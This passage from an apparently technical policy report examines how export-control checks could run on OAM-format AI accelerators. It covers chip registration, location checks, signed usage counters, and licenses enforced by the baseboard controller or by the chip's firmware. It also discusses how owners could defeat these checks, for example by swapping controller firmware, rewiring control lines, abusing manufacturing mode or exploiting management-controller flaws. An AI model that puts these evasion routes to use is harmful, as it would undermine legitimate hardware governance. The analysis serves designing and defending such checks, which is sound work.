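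The tool was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programs. It will now require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use it to show US export officials which GPUs they have and where. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also plans site inspections but has not published any penalties.

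Public accounts give few details of the location method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server telemetry and communication delays, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit. Nvidia says it groups servers that customers have "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location", so some of the location data may be what the customer entered. Timed replies would be much stronger evidence than customer entries, so the method matters more than the number of GPUs covered.

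Fleet Intelligence shows that a chip maker can deploy a location tool without the BMC or the baseboard. Nvidia may later add a route through them. The program of CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, lists a June talk on extending Nvidia's attestation to Fleet Intelligence and to out-of-band use. It is unclear whether AMD or Intel offers a comparable tool for OAMs.

### Usage reporting

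The standard telemetry does not count operations, and power readings allow only a rough estimate of the number. A useful report would need a counter inside the accelerator and a signature on its value.

The counter could keep a separate total for each number format. A 64-bit counter, a common size, can count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An MI300X running at its peak sparse FP8 rate of 5.2 quadrillion operations a second would fill it in 59 minutes, so the firmware would have to count in larger units, such as billions of operations.

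The firmware would also need to save the totals regularly to permanent memory, or an owner could erase them by restarting the server. If it saved them every minute, an owner could still hide up to a minute of work with each sudden shutdown.

These totals would need their own signed message, because OCP's attestation specification excludes data that changes often from ordinary SPDM measurements. A message with five 8-byte totals, a random number and a signature would be about 204 bytes and take 2 ms to send at 1 MHz. Hourly reports over 90 days would add up to 440 kB per module. The SMBus port is fast enough for this check, and a delay of a few seconds would do no harm.

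Version 0.5's vendor-defined format could carry the report, but the makers would have to agree on its contents, including how to treat a number format that only one vendor's chip supports. The method would work on deployed accelerators only if the hardware already counted operations in a way that firmware could read.

Even a perfect count would not show who rents the chips, which is what the new US rule on remote access concerns. An accelerator has no standard field for the customer's name, so a verifier would have to get the names from the cloud company's accounts. The verifier could then compare the hours billed to each customer with the work the chips reported.

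### A limit or an expiring license

A rule could limit an accelerator's speed, its links to other chips, or how long it operates. A controller outside the accelerator or the accelerator's own firmware could enforce the rule.

#### Enforcement by the controller

A UBB controller that holds a license with an expiry date could enforce it through wires that OAM baseboards already have. While the license is valid, the controller would enable the module's power and release its reset as usual. After the license expires, the controller could pull the power-reduction lines low or keep the module in reset at the next start.

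Some software controls exist too, such as the power limit and reset commands that version 0.5 requires for PCIe cards. Its diagram for UBBs includes records named "Controls", the Redfish term for adjustable settings, but doesn't list which settings a board must have.

This design needs no change to the accelerator. A server maker could add it through a firmware update to the BMC or the UBB controller, and the power-enable and reset lines have the same meaning on every vendor's OAM. A controller can also track the date because it keeps running while the accelerators are off.

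However, the accelerator itself remains unrestricted. An owner could install different controller firmware, rewire the control lines or move the module to another baseboard. An owner may have an easier way to remove a power limit set in software. Version 0.5 requires a "reset to defaults" command on PCIe cards, and if that command also clears the limit, anyone allowed to send it could remove the restriction.

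Regulators would also have to test how much the power-reduction lines slow each product. Only the power-enable and reset lines have a definite effect, because they stop the accelerator completely.

#### A license inside the accelerator

In the second design, the accelerator's firmware checks a license that an authority has signed. The controller only delivers the file. One renewal could go as follows:

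1. The accelerator issues a request with its identity and a new random number, and signs it.
2. The authority checks the register and signs a license that includes the same identity and random number.
3. The controller passes the license to the accelerator. At about 300 bytes, this takes 3 ms at 1 MHz.
4. The accelerator checks the authority's signature, its own identity and the random number.
5. It stores the new limit and discards the random number, so nobody can use the same license twice.
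6. When the license runs out, the firmware slows the chip or refuses new work.

To defeat this check, an owner would need older firmware without it, a flaw in the current firmware or the authority's private key. Moving the module to another baseboard wouldn't work, and neither would replacing the controller, because the replacement couldn't produce the authority's signature.

The r2.0 v0.75 draft defines none of the messages this would need, and the maker would have to write the firmware. The expiry date is also a problem, because a clock on an OAM would stop when the server was off unless the module had its own battery. Without one, an accelerator couldn't reliably detect that it had been off for a month, and a date from the owner's BMC wouldn't be trustworthy.

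The authority could instead license hours of operation. A license for 2,160 hours would cover 90 days of continuous use, and the accelerator would need only a counter in permanent memory. A chip that ran half the time would keep its license for 180 days. If the license had to expire on a calendar date, the accelerator could request a signed time from the authority at every start and count forward from there. It could then not start without contacting the authority.

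Makers would also have to keep special operating modes from bypassing the license check. The r2.0 v0.75 pin list includes a line that the baseboard can pull low to put the module into "manufacturing mode". The draft doesn't describe what changes in that mode. If a product skipped the license check in that mode, an owner could avoid the license by changing the voltage on one wire.

The license format and the authority's key could be the same for all vendors. Each vendor would still need to build the check into its own firmware, and chips without suitable permanent memory might not be able to support it.

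Limits on cluster size need a different control. Gaudi 3's port setting can cut a module's links to other servers, but the setting is specific to Intel and lasts only until the next power cycle. The OAM draft has five lines that signal to some modules how the board connects them, but the baseboard sets those lines, so they offer no protection against the board's owner. An accelerator could enforce a cluster limit reliably only if its own firmware controlled the links under a signed license.

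### The five checks compared

The table splits the last check into its two designs. "Partly" in the last column means vendors could share the messages but would need separate data or firmware.

| Check | Channel | What exists | What is missing | Same design for every vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | SPDM over MCTP | Certificates and signed challenge | Mandatory attestation, a register, factory records | Partly: separate root keys |
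| Approved firmware | PLDM for updates, SPDM for evidence | Firmware update and signed measurements | Mandatory attestation, approved lists, outside access | Partly: separate lists |
| Location | In-band route preferred, SMBus possible | Signed challenge | Trusted servers, limits on delay, driver support | Partly: signing times differ |
| Usage reporting | Vendor-defined message over MCTP | Unsigned power and health readings | Signed operation counter, agreed definitions | Not yet |
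| Limit set by the controller | Power, reset and power-reduction lines | The signals themselves | License check in the controller, protection against the owner | Yes for on and off, no for reduced power |
| License inside the accelerator | Vendor-defined message over MCTP | A way to deliver the file | Firmware, permanent counter, common format | Partly: shared format, separate firmware |

Registration and approved firmware come closest to working with current standards. The limit set by the controller is the easiest to apply to several vendors' existing modules, but also the easiest for an owner to remove.

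### Objections and replies

An expiring license could interrupt legitimate work. Large training jobs usually need all their accelerators at once, so one module that fails to renew its license can halt the others. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 modules and one renewal in 100,000 wrongly fails. With daily renewals, a failure would occur about every ten days. With renewals every 90 days, one would occur about every two and a half years. Early renewals and a gradual slowdown would reduce the damage further. But a 90-day license would also let a smuggled accelerator keep working for up to 90 days. The first three checks avoid most of this problem, since a failed check could lead to a phone call or an inspection instead of a shutdown.

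Privacy is a stronger objection to usage reporting than to the other checks. Frequent readings can reveal when a company is training a model, and a count of operations can suggest the model's size. A monthly total would reveal less than a reading every second, and a location check could return only whether the chip is in the permitted region. Some customers may also not want their supplier to know how busy their chips are, and Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia. An independent verifier might suit them better, although it would become a target for spies.

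The industry has been publicly skeptical about cost and feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is better evidence of feasibility. The tool is also free to use, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

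That evidence applies to in-band monitoring of recent Nvidia chips. AMD and Intel would have to pay for their own firmware and testing, and the expense per accelerator would be higher if they sold fewer. If an OAM lacks an identity key, a firmware update could not fully make up for the missing hardware. Common messages would save verifiers much more money than they would save accelerator makers.

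The most serious objection is that a government or an intruder with the power to stop accelerators could misuse it to shut down another country's data centers. For Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia responds that customers install the agent themselves and can inspect its source code, and that the software only observes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled GPU. The same response works for registration, location and usage reporting on OAMs, but not for limits or licenses, which are meant to restrict the chip.

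A license that can only add operating time would reduce the danger, because a thief who stole the signing key could not use it to stop chips early, though the thief could license smuggled ones. The authority could still refuse renewals for political reasons. Requiring signatures from two independent bodies would make theft harder, but it would also let either body block a renewal. Foreign buyers would probably care more about who holds the signing keys than about the wording of the license.

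A verifier also doesn't need general access to the controller. For the signed checks, it doesn't need to log in at all, because the operator can pass the verifier's random number to the accelerator and return the reply. General access would be risky because version 0.5 includes Redfish commands that deliberately cause memory and PCIe errors for testing. A verifier whose account allowed those commands could crash a customer's work.

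## Can an outside party trust a path that the server's owner controls?

An outside party can use the owner's management path to carry signed messages, but can't assume that what it reports is true. OCP and DMTF designed these channels for people looking after their own machines. OCP's OAM r2.0 v0.75 draft, for example, gives the purpose of attestation as helping to "establish trust between the devices". This design assumes that the attacker is a hacker or a thief and that the defender runs the controller. In a governance check, the owner runs the controller and may have something to hide.

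### Who runs each part of the path

| Part | Who administers it | When a regulator has to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Server's BMC | Operator, with firmware from the server maker | For every unsigned reading |
| UBB controller | Operator, with firmware from the board's maker | For every unsigned reading, and for any limit the controller enforces |
| Management network | Operator | For delivery of messages |
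| Update schedule | Operator | For any rule that needs new firmware |
| Accelerator firmware | Maker signs it, operator installs it | For signed evidence and for any limit inside the chip |

A regulator can reduce its reliance on the operator to little more than message delivery, but it still has to trust the maker, because every signed check depends on the maker's keys and firmware.

The company that operates the servers may not be the one using the chips. Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* points out that even when customers rent whole GPU servers, those servers may still be on a management network that the provider runs for several customers. A rule aimed at such a customer would depend on the provider's cooperation, and the customer might be unable to produce out-of-band evidence even if it wanted to.

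A regulator might prefer to attach its own controller to the board, but version 0.5 of the OCP management interfaces makes this awkward. For PCIe cards, Blocker and colleagues forbid two primary controllers from sharing the memory chip that holds the card's identity, because the two are hard to coordinate reliably. They expect a UBB to have an identical memory chip. The regulator's device would therefore have to replace the owner's controller or send requests through it, and the owner could still unplug the device.

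### Three ways to get an answer

The table shows what a dishonest or compromised controller could do under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Withhold | Delay | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller reports unsigned readings | Yes | Yes, and it can present old readings as new | Yes, and it can invent readings for a missing module |
| Accelerator signs evidence, controller relays it | Yes | Yes, up to the verifier's deadline | No, but it can misstate which server the evidence came from |
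| Accelerator enforces a rule itself | Yes, but the accelerator then reaches its limit | Yes, at the owner's expense | No, unless the firmware or a key fails |

Unsigned readings are useful mainly when the verifier can compare them with something the controller can't alter. Suppose eight modules average 600 W each, but the controller reports 150 W each. The modules would draw 4.8 kW in total against a reported 1.2 kW, so a separate meter on the server's supply would show a gap of at least 3.6 kW. Without the meter, the verifier has only the operator's word, which still has some value because a company that files false readings may be breaking the law.

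The accelerator's signature prevents the controller from falsifying the signed data, but not anything else it reports. For example, if a verifier receives a signed identity with an unsigned power reading, the controller could have paired a busy module's identity with an idle module's reading. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to sign the reading and the verifier's random number together.

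If the verifier only collects evidence, an owner with something to hide gains by withholding it. Requiring an expiring license to run the accelerator changes that incentive, because an owner who withholds evidence loses computing time when the license lapses. This is probably the best argument for enforcement inside the chip, although it fails if a firmware flaw lets the owner skip the license check.

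The ranking is different if the owner is honest and an outsider attacks the controller. The intruder could make a law-abiding operator look like a smuggler by dropping signed replies, though a phone call and an inspection would probably correct the mistake. The intruder could also stop the operator's accelerators by blocking license renewals.

### When no reply comes

A module may fail to respond because its server is off, its controller has crashed, a technician has removed it for repair, or someone has moved it to another country. The verifier can't tell these cases apart, and a signature can't help because there is no response to sign.

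Deadlines help because most modules that go silent for ordinary reasons come back. Suppose an operator has 10,000 modules. On one day, 200 are silent for ordinary reasons and another 20 because the operator has secretly sold them abroad. If half of the remaining ordinary outages end each day, 25 of the 200 modules are still silent after three days and about two after a week. By then, the verifier's list of silent modules has shrunk from 220 to about 22, and 20 of them are the ones sold abroad. Some real repairs would take longer, for instance when a part is on back order, so the actual list would be longer.

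A deadline gives a smuggler a head start. Requests at random times, with a limit on how many a module may miss, would also help catch an owner who runs forbidden firmware between weekly replies. With four requests a day, a module gets 120 in a 30-day month, and a 5% allowance permits six misses. Three days of hidden use would cause about 12 misses. A genuine three-day repair would exceed the allowance too, so the operator would have to explain it.

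Modules that have failed permanently are harder to account for because they can no longer sign anything. An operator could declare a working module broken and sell it. Inspectors can detect this by checking a random sample. If an operator declares 200 modules broken and 20 of those are actually abroad, an inspector who asks to see 30 at random has about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the missing modules. However, the inspector would need access to a secure building and could identify a dead module only by its label and markings. Requiring operators to return failed modules to the maker would be more reliable, but it would add shipping costs and conflict with some customers' rules against letting used hardware leave the site.

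With a default limit, an accelerator without a recent license slows down whatever the reason, so the verifier doesn't have to decide what missing reports mean. However, network faults and outages at the licensing authority can then slow down honest operators' accelerators too. Deadlines and inspections could start with existing signed evidence, while a default limit that the owner can't override needs new firmware in the accelerator.

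### The security record of management controllers

Even an honest operator may not fully control its controllers. In June 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC software package, to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw let attackers bypass the login check. Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw three months before the listing, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog.

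In 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Cisco Products* covered a login flaw in Cisco's server controller with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The same year, the security firm runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* reported flaws in eight families of management products, including those of Dell, HPE, Supermicro and China's H3C. The list also includes OpenBMC, which AMD uses on its UBB controller, but runZero had not yet published the details, so it is unknown whether AMD's version is affected.

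Poor configuration adds to the problem. Express Computer reports that a scan by the security firm Lava found nearly 37,000 management controllers reachable from the public internet. About two-thirds had a login weakness that researchers documented in 2013.

#### Advisories for a server with eight OAMs

Some of the advisories apply directly to OAM servers. Supermicro's *AS -8126GS-TNMR* describes a server that holds eight AMD MI325X or MI350X modules on an H14DSG-OD motherboard. Supermicro advertises the server as having signed firmware and secure updates. In January 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* listed that motherboard among more than 100 products with flaws in how the BMC checks firmware signatures, which could have let an attacker install altered firmware. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of June 2026 lists the same motherboard for a different flaw, which could lead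 to permanent compromise of the BMC. In both cases, Supermicro released fixes and was not aware of any malicious use.

A patch doesn't always fully fix a flaw. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that one of two earlier Supermicro flaws, from 2025, existed because the patch for a previous flaw was incomplete.

Supermicro rates the January and June flaws at 7.2 out of 10. The standard scoring formula lowers the rating because the attacker needs administrator rights. If the flaws had the same effects but required no login, they would score 9.8, the same as Cisco's. The lower rating makes sense for an operator but not for a verifier, because a dishonest owner has those rights from the start. A regulator that used these scores to decide which flaws to fix first would underrate the ones most useful to a cheating owner.

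#### From one controller to the next

A separate controller on the baseboard doesn't necessarily add an independent check. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in several of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation systems that could let an administrator of the server's BMC also become administrator of the baseboard's controller. A UAE Cyber Security Council alert describes the same kind of flaw on Nvidia's earlier eight-GPU Hopper boards, which firmware version 1.6.0 fixed. Neither is an OAM product, but their controllers are arranged very similarly. If a UBB had a flaw like this, an owner could use the BMC to take over a license check in the UBB controller.

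Limited accounts have failed too. IBM's *Security Bulletin* for its Power servers describes a flaw that let users with read-only access to OpenBMC make themselves administrators. An operator that gave an outside auditor a read-only account on an affected server would have unintentionally given the auditor a way to become an administrator. CERT.hr's later *CVE-2026-18849* (2026) describes a flaw in the update process of IBM's OpenBMC firmware that could let an administrator run arbitrary code on the controller.

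These advisories don't show how often attackers succeed, and only the AMI flaw is on a government list of exploited flaws. Vendors that look harder for flaws also publish more of them. Still, the flaws affect products from enough manufacturers that anyone running a governance check should treat every controller on the path as possibly compromised, even those run by trusted operators.

### Remote control as a target

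A law that required every accelerator to accept outside commands would give attackers a valuable target. An intruder who could misuse the commands might stop data centers at several companies at once, and a format common to all vendors would make the attack easier to repeat. Designers of limits and licenses can reduce this risk in several ways, but none eliminates it.

The accelerator could accept just two governance messages: a request for signed evidence and a license that adds operating time. Neither would let the sender reset a chip, replace its firmware or read a customer's data. Supporting only two messages would also take less code, which leaves fewer places for a flaw. If the law did require a stop command, the firmware could wait 14 days before acting on it. The delay would give the owner time to object, but it would also let a smuggler keep using the chip for those 14 days.

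Requiring signatures from any two of three authorizing bodies would make theft harder without letting one body block a renewal. Suppose each body has an independent 2% chance per year of losing its key to a thief. The chance that a thief gets at least two keys in a year is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single body. The same arithmetic applies to refusals, since a renewal fails only if two bodies refuse. The advantage mostly disappears if all three use the same software, because one flaw could then expose every key.

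The operator's controller relays every message, so the operator can keep a copy for audit and reject anything outside the agreed format. Control of the path therefore protects the operator, even though it is a weakness for the verifier. That protection is a reason to sign governance messages without encrypting them, at least on the operator's side of the network, because an encrypted session between the authority and the accelerator would hide the content from the operator as well as from intruders.

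An outside laboratory could examine the firmware's source code, build it and publish the hash, which verifiers could compare with the accelerator's signed measurements. Customers can also find flaws. Supermicro credits a team at CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, with finding the June 2026 flaw. The laboratory would have to repeat its review for each release, and urgent security fixes might not be able to wait for it.

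The operator could have its own server collect the verifier's random numbers and send back the replies, so that all connections start from inside the operator's network. This could give a regulator access while the operator still follows runZero's advice to keep management controllers off the public internet and restrict access to trusted addresses.

### Three kinds of owner

**A cooperative cloud operator** wants to keep buying accelerators and usually has a legal department that takes export rules seriously. Signed evidence and occasional inspections are probably enough, and unsigned readings can help explain an odd result. The main dangers are a compromised controller, a dishonest employee or a customer who breaks the rules without the operator's knowledge. A regulator could reasonably ask how the operator separates its customers' management networks. The regulator would gain little from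 a license that can stop the chips, and the operator would bear the risk of the chips being stopped by mistake.

The buyer of a smuggled server will probably never respond to a verifier, and can keep the management port disconnected while still using the accelerators. Signed evidence would then show only that the modules have stopped responding at their registered site, which could lead investigators to the seller but not to the server. A license inside the accelerator would still affect the chip if it was installed before the diversion, since a smuggler has no reason to install one afterwards.

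Version 0.5 lists "a healthy secondary market" for GPU parts among its aims, so a change of owner is not suspicious in itself. A register would need a quick way to record sales. If recording a sale took months, honest buyers would also have modules that had stopped reporting or were not where the register listed them, and smuggled modules would be harder to pick out.

**A state that makes its own modules and boards** holds the root keys, signs the firmware and writes the controllers' software. It could give a valid certificate to any chip, or to a program imitating one. It could also build modules and never register them. A license inside the accelerator would restrict only the chips on which the state chose to enforce it. The standards don't prevent a state from building its own hardware, since OCP publishes them under an open license.

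A verifier facing such a state would need evidence that doesn't depend on the state's keys. It could count chips at the factory, measure a data center's power use from outside the server, or take random modules apart to compare them with an agreed design. The state would have to grant access for all of these in a treaty or similar agreement. If it did, common SPDM and PLDM messages would let inspectors use the same equipment on both sides' modules, but they would still have to establish that the keys used to sign the replies were inside real chips.
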